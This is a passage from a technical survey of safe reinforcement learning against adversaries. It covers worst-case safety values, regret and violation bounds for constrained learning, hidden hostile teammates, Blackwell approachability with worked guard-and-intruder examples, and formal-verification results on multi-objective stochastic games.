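where $s'$ is the next state. So that repeated updates converge, they replace the right-hand side with $(1-\gamma)\ell(s)+\gamma\min\{\cdots\}$, where the minimum is the same as before. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original safety value.

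A short calculation, not in the paper, shows how close to 1 $\gamma$ may have to be. Suppose the margin is 1 for $k$ steps and then drops to −1 permanently. The discounted value at the start is $1-2\gamma^k$, which for $\gamma=0.99$ is positive once $k$ reaches 69. The method would therefore classify a state as safe even if the opponent can force an accident 69 steps later. In a finite model, a discount factor close enough to 1 removes this error, and the elimination method avoids it altogether.

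Li and colleagues' dual policy iteration improves a safety policy and a task policy together. It computes the safety policy's worst-case margin from every state and switches to the actions with the best margins. This also gives an invariant set, which never shrinks as the safety policy improves. Within this set, a small linear programme in each state finds the mixture of safe actions with the best worst-case discounted reward. Outside the set, the task policy copies the safety policy. Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to optimal ones when the state and action sets are finite and the transitions are deterministic.

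Their practical version uses neural networks and trains one adversary to reduce the reward and another to break the safety rule. They tested it in simulations of a cart balancing a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker, with five random seeds each. In the cart task, the adversary could push with half the controller's maximum force, and the pole's angle had to stay within 0.2 of upright. Only this method and a simpler variant trained without the reward adversary stayed safe whether they faced no adversary, the reward adversary or the safety adversary. Two earlier safe-learning methods stayed safe only without disturbances.

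The test adversaries came from the new method's own training, so an adversary trained from scratch against the finished policy might still find a weakness. The convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks.

### Learning with a limit on total harm

A limit on total harm over an episode can't be reduced to a list of permitted actions. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) studies this problem with unknown dynamics. Its example is a car merging into a busy lane, where merging aggressively may provoke another driver to block the car and hesitating may encourage others to close the gap. Ganguly and colleagues believe their work is the first on safety-constrained learning with an explicit adversary, but Li and colleagues had already studied the case where rules must hold at every step.

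In each episode, the learner chooses its policy using the most favourable dynamics that still fit the data, then chooses an adversary using the least favourable ones. It runs the policy against the adversary and updates its model. The learner must therefore control the adversary during training, as it could in a simulator.

Ganguly and colleagues avoid ordinary pricing because the worst adversaries for the reward and the constraint may differ. If $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_u$ a total safety score and $b$ its required minimum, they maximise

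$$\min_{\mu}\Big\{J_r(\pi,\mu)-\lambda\,\max\big(b-J_u(\pi,\mu),\,0\big)\Big\}$$

for a large fixed $\lambda$. This formula still has only one adversary, which has to trade lost reward against violations. At the junction, the same penalty makes the robot enter with probability $0.1\lambda/(\lambda-0.8)$ for any $\lambda$ above 1. With $\lambda=30$, this is 0.1027, slightly above the limit, and no finite $\lambda$ removes the excess. With a separate adversary for each term, any $\lambda$ above 0.2 would give exactly 0.1.

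The main theorem bounds two totals over $T$ episodes. The regret $R_T$ is the total shortfall in worst-case reward compared with the best feasible policy. The violation $V_T$ adds up each episode's shortfall below $b$, so good episodes can't compensate for bad ones. With high probability,

$$R_T=O\big((L_r+\lambda L_u)K_T\sqrt{T}\big),\qquad V_T=O\big(L_u(1+\alpha)K_T\sqrt{T}\big),\qquad K_T=\beta_T^{H}C^{H}H^{3/2}\sqrt{\Gamma_T}.$$

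Here $H$ is the episode length, and $L_r$ and $L_u$ limit how sharply the reward and the safety score can change. $C$ depends on the smoothness of the dynamics and the policies, $\beta_T$ on the width of the confidence intervals, and $\Gamma_T$ on how hard the dynamics are to learn.

Ganguly and colleagues set $\lambda=T^{\kappa}$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1/2. The $\sqrt T$ in the violation bound understates its growth because $\alpha$ is not a constant. The proof uses $\alpha$ to absorb a term of order $H/\lambda$ per episode, which adds up to $HT^{1-\kappa}$. Regret grows like $T^{1/2+\kappa}$, so the two rates balance at $\kappa=1/4$, where both are $T^{3/4}$ if the other factors stay bounded. Ignoring constants, the average violation over 10,000 episodes is then 0.1 per episode, compared with 0.01 at a $\sqrt T$ rate.

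$V_T$ also measures violations only against the adversary that the algorithm chooses, which may not be the worst one for safety. A short argument that isn't in the paper limits how much this matters. The algorithm's adversary minimises the penalised score, so if another opponent could cause a much larger violation, the algorithm would have chosen it. Any further violation is therefore at most of order $H/\lambda$ plus the model error, which doesn't change the overall rate.

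This covers only opponents whose actions depend on the current state and vary smoothly with it. The constant $C^H$ grows exponentially with the episode length $H$. If all the smoothness constants are 1, $C$ is about 6.9, and $C^{10}$ is about 255 million. The agent's policies must also be deterministic, so in the aisle the agent could meet a collision limit of 0.1 against every opponent only by waiting every time.

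Ganguly and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart and keep a total cost, based on the cart's distance from the centre, below 30. The agent came close to the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed below the limit. An otherwise similar method that ignores the constraint exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes and stayed above it. In the second task, keeping a pendulum upright, the unconstrained method earned more reward but remained unsafe. Ganguly and colleagues did not compare the algorithm with other constrained methods, so the tests show that enforcing the limit works but not that this algorithm enforces it better than others.

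### Hostile teammates that stay hidden

Sun and Wang's learner can't choose its adversary. It observes the planned actions, the rewards and the states, but not which teammates are hostile or what they actually do. It aims to maximize the worst-case total reward over an episode of fixed length. There is no separate cost limit, but the analysis also applies to a single cost if each step's reward is 1 minus the cost.

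Security regret measures learning by comparing the best achievable guarantee with the guarantee of the policy used in each episode. It equals the shortfall in the learner's actual expected rewards plus a response gap, which measures how much more harm the attackers could have done.

Suppose a team can use aisle 1 or aisle 2, and a hostile teammate can block exactly one of them. The teammate never blocks it during training, so every trip earns 1 and the data look the same whichever aisle is vulnerable. A policy that uses the vulnerable aisle guarantees nothing, but the learner can't tell which aisle that is. Over $K$ episodes, the learner's expected security regret is at least $K/2$ in one of the two cases. Sun and Wang prove this lower bound for every learning algorithm, even one that knows which teammate is hostile.

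Good behaviour during training therefore doesn't show that a teammate is harmless. Someone has to specify what a compromised teammate could do. If the designer also knows the physical dynamics, or a set that contains them, the worst-case calculation for a fixed policy gives a guarantee without learning.

Learning is easier when attackers always do their worst, because the response gap is then zero. In this case, Sun and Wang's algorithm has an expected security regret of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of joint actions. For two states, two robots with two actions each and ten-step episodes, this bound, with their constants, improves on the trivial bound of $HK$ only after about three billion episodes. The algorithm must also solve a difficult optimisation problem almost exactly in each episode, and Sun and Wang don't give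 a polynomial-time method for this.

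## Several constraints against every opponent

When only one cost matters, an agent can use the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. With several costs, a policy that keeps one within its limit may let another exceed its own, and sometimes no stationary policy meets all the limits against every opponent. An agent that tracks its average costs and adapts can often still meet them all. In 1956, David Blackwell found the exact condition under which this is possible in repeated games.

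### Two doors

At each step, a guard watches one of two doors and an intruder tries one of them. Neither sees the other's choice in advance, and the guard misses the intruder if they choose different doors. Under limit 1, the guard may not miss the intruder more often than someone who always watches door 1. Limit 2 is the same for door 2. The table gives the excess over limit 1 and limit 2, in that order.

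| | Intruder tries door 1 | Intruder tries door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches door 1 | 0 and −1 | 0 and 1 |
| Guard watches door 2 | 1 and 0 | −1 and 0 |

The guard can easily keep either limit alone. Always watching door 1, for example, meets limit 1 exactly. But if the guard watches door 1 with a fixed probability $x$, the excess over limit 1 is $1-x$ per step against an intruder who always tries door 1, and the excess over limit 2 is $x$ per step against one who always tries door 2. At least one of these is 1/2 or more, so an intruder can make any stationary policy exceed one of the limits by at least 1/2 per step.

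An adaptive guard adds up the excess over each limit and watches each door with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If the totals are 6 and 2, the guard watches door 1 with probability 0.75. The totals then change on average by 0.25 and −0.75 if the intruder tries door 1, and by −0.25 and 0.75 if the intruder tries door 2. In both cases, the average change is perpendicular to the line from the origin to (6, 2), since $6\cdot 0.25-2\cdot 0.75=0$.

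A step of length 1 at right angles hardly increases the distance from the origin. The squared distance is 40 before the step and at most 41 on average after it. Over $T$ steps, the squared distance therefore grows to at most $T$ on average, and the expected average excess over either limit is at most $1/\sqrt T$, which is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Kwon and colleagues prove a general bound that gives the same rate. They also mention Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching, a method of this kind whose modern variants are among the best for large games such as poker.

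These limits are relative. An intruder who tosses a coin gets past half the time whatever the guard does, so no guard could stay within an absolute limit of 0.3 misses per step.

### Blackwell's theorem

Let $c(x,y)$ be the vector of expected costs when the agent randomises according to $x$ and the opponent according to $y$. Let $S$ be a closed convex set of acceptable average cost vectors, such as all those within the limits. The set $S$ is approachable if the agent can steer its running average towards $S$ whatever the opponent does. Blackwell proved that this is possible exactly when

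$$\text{for every } y \text{ there is an } x \text{ with } c(x,y)\in S .$$

A stationary guarantee needs a single $x$ that works for every $y$. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give an example where no such $x$ exists. Each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the agent wants the two numbers to match. Each choice by the opponent has a matching reply, but no fixed number matches every choice. If the agent instead copies the opponent's previous number, the averages of the two players' numbers differ by at most $1/T$ after $T$ steps.

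A guard who knew the intruder's probabilities would watch the likelier door and miss no more often than someone who always watched the same door. By the theorem, because such a reply exists for any probabilities, the real guard can drive the average to $S$ without ever learning them. Conversely, if some $y$ has no acceptable reply, the opponent can keep playing it and hold the average outside $S$. For example, an intruder who chooses doors by coin toss can keep the guard's miss rate above an absolute limit of 0.3.

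When the running average $a$ lies outside $S$, the agent steers it towards the nearest point $p$ of $S$. The line through $p$ perpendicular to the segment from $a$ to $p$ has $a$ on one side and all of $S$ on the other. (With more than two costs, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.) The agent chooses an $x$ for which the next expected cost vector lies on the line or on the same side as $S$, whatever the opponent does. This pulls the average towards $S$, and the agent then repeats the calculation from the new average.

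Measuring costs only along the direction from $p$ to $a$ shows why such an $x$ exists. This leaves a zero-sum game with a single cost, and by the minimax theorem its value is the same whichever player moves first. Since the agent has an acceptable reply to every $y$, some single $x$ keeps this cost low enough against every $y$. The direction changes as the average moves, and the right $x$ changes with it.

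Let $d_t$ be the distance from the average to $S$ after $t$ steps, and suppose that no cost vector is further than $D$ from the nearest points used along the way. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[t^2d_t^2\big]\le \mathbb E\big[(t-1)^2d_{t-1}^2\big]+D^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb E[d_T]\le \frac{D}{\sqrt T}.$$

*Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) states the bound as $2L/\sqrt T$, where $L$ is the maximum length of a cost vector.

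For upper limits $d_1,\dots,d_K$, the direction has one entry per limit, equal to the current excess, or zero if the agent is keeping that limit. At each step, the agent therefore minimises the worst case of a weighted sum of costs, with the most weight on the limits it has exceeded most. Blackwell's condition becomes

$$\min_x\max_y\ \sum_k w_k\big(c_k(x,y)-d_k\big)\le 0\qquad\text{for all weights } w_k\ge 0 .$$

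With a single limit, this means comparing the value of one game with that limit. With several limits, each choice of weights defines its own game, and these games may have different optimal policies.

The order of moves cannot be swapped if the opponent can react to the agent's current action. An intruder who saw the guard's choice first would always try the other door. The two excesses would then add up to 1 at every step, so at least one would average 1/2 or more, however the guard adapted. *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory* (Telgarsky, 2011) shows that steering works even without a minimax theorem, provided the agent can force the cost vector to the right side of every such line while moving first. Without that theorem, having a reply to each opponent may not be enough.

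### A minimum reward as another limit

The steering strategy can also guarantee a minimum reward, because that is one more limit. At the blind junction in the previous section, the robot had to keep near misses to 10% of meetings. Entering earned 0.2 if the other robot dawdled. If the other robot rushed, entering earned 1 but caused a near miss. The best stationary policy guaranteed a reward of 0.02.

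An adaptive robot can guarantee a long-run average reward of 0.1 per meeting by entering whenever one more near miss would still keep near misses to at most 10% of the meetings so far, and waiting otherwise. This rule never breaks the limit. The robot waits only when another near miss would exceed 10%, and by then the near misses alone have earned it almost 0.1 per meeting. At every meeting after its last wait, it earns at least 0.2. Its total reward after $T$ meetings is therefore at least $0.1T-1$.

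However, the rule lets the robot save up unused near misses. After 1,000 meetings without one, it could have 111 in a row without breaking the rule. A limit on the running average restricts how much harm occurs, but not how close together the incidents are.

The figure of 0.1 is also the value of the priced problem in the previous section, and this is no coincidence. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, show that the highest reward an adaptive agent can guarantee within its limits is

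$$v=\min_y\ \max_{x:\ c(x,y)\le d}\ r(x,y),$$

provided that the agent has a reply within the limits to every $y$. For a fixed $y$, the agent's choice is a linear programme, so suitable multipliers on the costs give the same value. For fixed multipliers, the minimax theorem swaps the agent and the opponent. The best value of the priced problem is therefore $v$. In repeated games, the duality gap against a single adversary is exactly what an agent loses by using a stationary policy.

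### The best reward in hindsight

Ideally, an agent would also do better than $v$ when its opponent is harmless. Without constraints, this is possible. Hannan showed in 1957 that an agent can earn, in the long run, as much per step as the best fixed action would have earned against the same sequence of opponent moves. Mannor and colleagues found that an agent with constraints can't, in general, match the best fixed policy that would have satisfied them.

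In the paper's example, the player chooses between a bold and a cautious action, and the opponent is calm or rough at each step. The average penalty must not exceed 0.

| | Calm opponent | Rough opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Reward 1, penalty −1 | Reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Cautious | Reward 0, penalty −1 | Reward −1, penalty −1 |

If the opponent is calm half the time, always being bold keeps within the limit and earns 1. The opponent exploits this by staying rough until the agent has been bold on at most three quarters of all steps. The agent must eventually drop to that share, because otherwise it would break the limit if the opponent stayed rough forever. The opponent then stays calm for as long as it has just been rough, and repeats the cycle. At the end of each calm phase, the opponent has been calm half the time, so the best reward in hindsight is 1, but the agent has averaged at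 most 7/8.

The agent can always attain a lower benchmark, the closed convex hull of the reward in hindsight. This is the largest convex function of the opponent's action frequencies that never exceeds the reward in hindsight. In the example, it is $1-q$, where $q$ is the share of rough steps, so the agent can secure only 1/2 at $q=1/2$. Mannor and colleagues prove that, with a single constraint, no higher continuous benchmark is attainable. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) extends this to benchmarks that need not be continuous, for opponents whose action frequencies are rational.

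The agent attains the convex hull by forecasting the opponent's next move and playing the best constrained reply to that forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated: across the steps where the agent forecasts a 30% chance of roughness, the opponent must be rough about 30% of the time. The agent then stays within its limits over each group of steps that share a forecast, and therefore over the whole run.

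The figures below come from applying the same result by Mannor and colleagues to the two robots that meet head-on in an aisle. The first robot must keep its collision rate at 0.1 against every opponent. In this example, the other robot never waits.

| How often the other robot passes left | Best rate of getting past, in hindsight | Rate an adaptive robot can secure | Best stationary policy within the limit |
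|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Against a partner that always passes left, the adaptive robot eventually gets past almost every time, and it stays within its collision limit even if the partner later turns hostile. At 0.9, the other robot can mix stretches in which it always passes left with stretches in which it does so only 82% of the time. During the 82% stretches, the first robot has to hold back in case the risk continues.

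*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) responds to the impossibility result by comparing the agent only with policies that would have met the budget over every window of $K$ steps. This excludes a policy that exceeds the budget during a long difficult phase and makes up for it in a later, easier one.

### Games with states

In a game with states, a new policy takes time to affect the average because the process must settle into its long-run behaviour. Steering still works if every pair of stationary policies leads to a single recurrent class of states. The agent computes the weights from its running average as before, solves the zero-sum game for the weighted long-run cost, and follows the resulting stationary policy for a while.

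Shimkin and Shwartz proved a theorem of this kind in 1993. *Approachability in Stackelberg Stochastic Games with Vector Costs* (Kalathil, Borkar and Jain, 2014) describes two early ways to decide when to change policy. The agent can change policy when the game returns to a fixed state, or hold each policy for a window of time and gradually lengthen the windows. Waiting for returns is slow in large games. If the game returns once in 1,000 steps, the agent changes policy only about 1,000 times in a million steps.

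Milman's 2006 theorem covers ergodic games, in which the process keeps visiting every state whatever the players do. The theorem does not describe the approachable sets geometrically, according to *Approachability of convex sets in generalized quitting games* (Flesch, Laraki and Perchet, 2016).

Kalathil and colleagues avoid the waiting by using a different game, in which the second player sees the agent's action before moving and both actions influence the next state. The agent can then update its policy at every step. They also give a learning algorithm for an unknown kernel. The algorithm requires an irreducible game because the learner has to keep exploring every state.

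### An uncertain kernel as part of the opponent's move

Kalathil and colleagues describe their model as a "game against nature", which suggests treating the uncertain kernel as part of the opponent's move. Suppose one adversary picks the other agents' actions in each state and an admissible row of the kernel for each joint action. If the uncertainty set is rectangular and has finitely many corner points, the adversary has finitely many moves, and the theorem for ergodic games applies. The agent needs to observe only the states and its own costs, not the row the adversary picked.

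When the adversary randomises between rows, the result is their average, which is also in the set if the set is convex. A stationary adversary therefore has the same effect as fixed policies for the other agents combined with one fixed kernel. An adaptive agent can then keep within all its limits in the long run, without knowing this combination in advance, if for each possible combination there is a policy that does so. This argument is not from a published source, and it requires a single recurrent group of states under every admissible kernel.

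The inspection example, in which a machine had to spend at least 10% of its time under inspection, shows how much this can gain. A stationary policy has to request inspections often enough to meet the 10% requirement even when requests have the lowest admissible probability of success. At the highest admissible probability, the machine is then under inspection 25% of the time and earns 0.750. Alternating between blocks of steps raised the guarantee only to 0.786. A machine that requests an inspection whenever its inspected share is below 10% works 90% of the time in the long run for every admissible probability, even one that changes at every step.

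The best robust stationary policy can therefore fall far short of what the agent can guarantee. If the set isn't rectangular, the designer can enlarge it until it is. As in the corridor, this is safe but may reject limits that the agent could keep.

### Irreversible moves

An agent can steer its average only if later steps can compensate for earlier ones. Suppose the first pair of choices at the two doors repeats forever. Blackwell's condition still holds because the guard has a good reply to every intruder, but only the first choices matter. Some intruder can then make the guard's expected excess over one of the limits at least 1/2, as it could against a stationary policy. Flesch and colleagues give a similar example in which every action is final.

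They study games that go on until someone takes an action that makes the current outcome permanent, as in the Big Match. In one of their examples, only player 1 can take such an action, and the expected average must approach 0, which amounts to two constraints, an upper bound and a lower bound.

| | Player 2 chooses left | Player 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |
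| Player 1 continues | 0 | −1 |

If player 2 chooses left with probability $y$, player 1 can stop with weight $1-y$, which makes the expected value in the table 0. Blackwell's condition therefore holds. Flesch and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient in games where only player 1 can stop, if player 1 knows how long the game will last. Player 1 then adjusts the probability of stopping to the time left. To give stopping and continuing equal weight with $n$ steps left, including the current one, player 1 stops with probability $1/(n+1)$. This probability is low at first, when stopping would fix most of the average, and rises towards the end.

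Player 1 fails if the game has no known end. Suppose player 2 tosses a coin at every step for a long time. Continuing averages −1/2 and stopping averages 1/2, so to keep the expected average near 0, player 1 must have stopped with probability about 1/2 or more. This contributes at least about 1/4 to the long-run average. If player 2 then plays left forever, continuing earns 0 and stopping earns 1, so the long-run average stays at about 1/4 or more.

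When only the opponent can make the outcome permanent, the condition for a guarantee without a known end is stricter. For every $y$ over the opponent's non-final actions, the agent needs a reply $x$ that stays within the limits against both $y$ and every final action, because its current behaviour could become permanent at any step. If the intruder could make a pair of door choices permanent, no guard could meet both limits, because every $x$ exceeds one of them by at least 1/2 against one of the doors.

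These results also concern expected averages. In Blackwell's repeated games and in ergodic games, a convex set that is approachable in expectation is also approachable on almost every run. With irreversible moves, a set can be approachable in expectation but not on almost every run, for example when an agent tosses a coin to choose one road permanently.

Steering can still help in such games. Kwon and colleagues apply it to absorbing games with a single payoff. One component of a cost vector tracks the payoffs along the way, and another tracks the risk of ending in a bad state. The resulting strategies come arbitrarily close to the best guarantee in all sufficiently long runs.

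### Results from formal verification

Computer scientists who design controllers for hardware and software study a related problem without assuming that every state remains reachable. In their usual model, the players take turns and everyone sees the state. Each state belongs to the controller, to an opponent or to chance. The controller must keep several long-run averages within their limits at once, such as average power use below 5 units and average delay below 10. The limits apply to the averages within a single run, and the controller must meet all of them with at least a given probability against every opponent.

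In 2015, Basset and co-authors gave a procedure for finding controllers that approximately meet such limits with probability 1. They applied it to the distribution of electric power on an aircraft, a problem that combines an opponent, random events and several averages. The procedure could confirm that a suitable controller existed, but it did not settle every case. *Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Generalized Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2016) gave exact answers, summarised below for controllers with finite memory.

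| | No opponent | With an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a suitable controller exists | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Memory the controller needs | None, if it may randomise | Exponential in the worst case, even if it may randomise |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is an opponent strategy that takes one fixed action in each of the opponent's states. Chatterjee and Doyen show that the opponent never needs a more complicated strategy. Once that strategy is fixed, the controller faces a problem without an opponent, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Completeness means the problem is among the hardest in coNP, so researchers don't expect an algorithm that stays fast on all large games.

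Unlimited memory can achieve more than finite memory, even without an opponent. Suppose a patrol robot has to spend at least half its time at each of two sites, and every trip between them takes one step. A robot with finite memory fails because it either stays at one site forever or spends a fixed share of its time travelling. If the robot makes each stay one step longer than the last, the share of time spent travelling falls to zero and it meets both requirements exactly. If the robot has to spend only 49% of its time at each site, it can leave its current site with probability 0.02 at each step, which takes no memory. With an opponent and unlimited memory, the decision problem remains coNP-complete when each average is the pessimistic one.

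These results also apply to a single agent with an uncertain kernel if the set of possible kernels is (s,a)-rectangular and the designer lists its corner points. Nature is then the opponent and moves after the agent. Since nature needs only one fixed choice for each state and action, a kernel that changes during the run is no worse than the worst fixed corner kernel, even with several limits and irreversible outcomes. The results don't extend to agents that act simultaneously, such as the guard and the intruder at the two doors, where taking turns would mean that whoever moved second always won.
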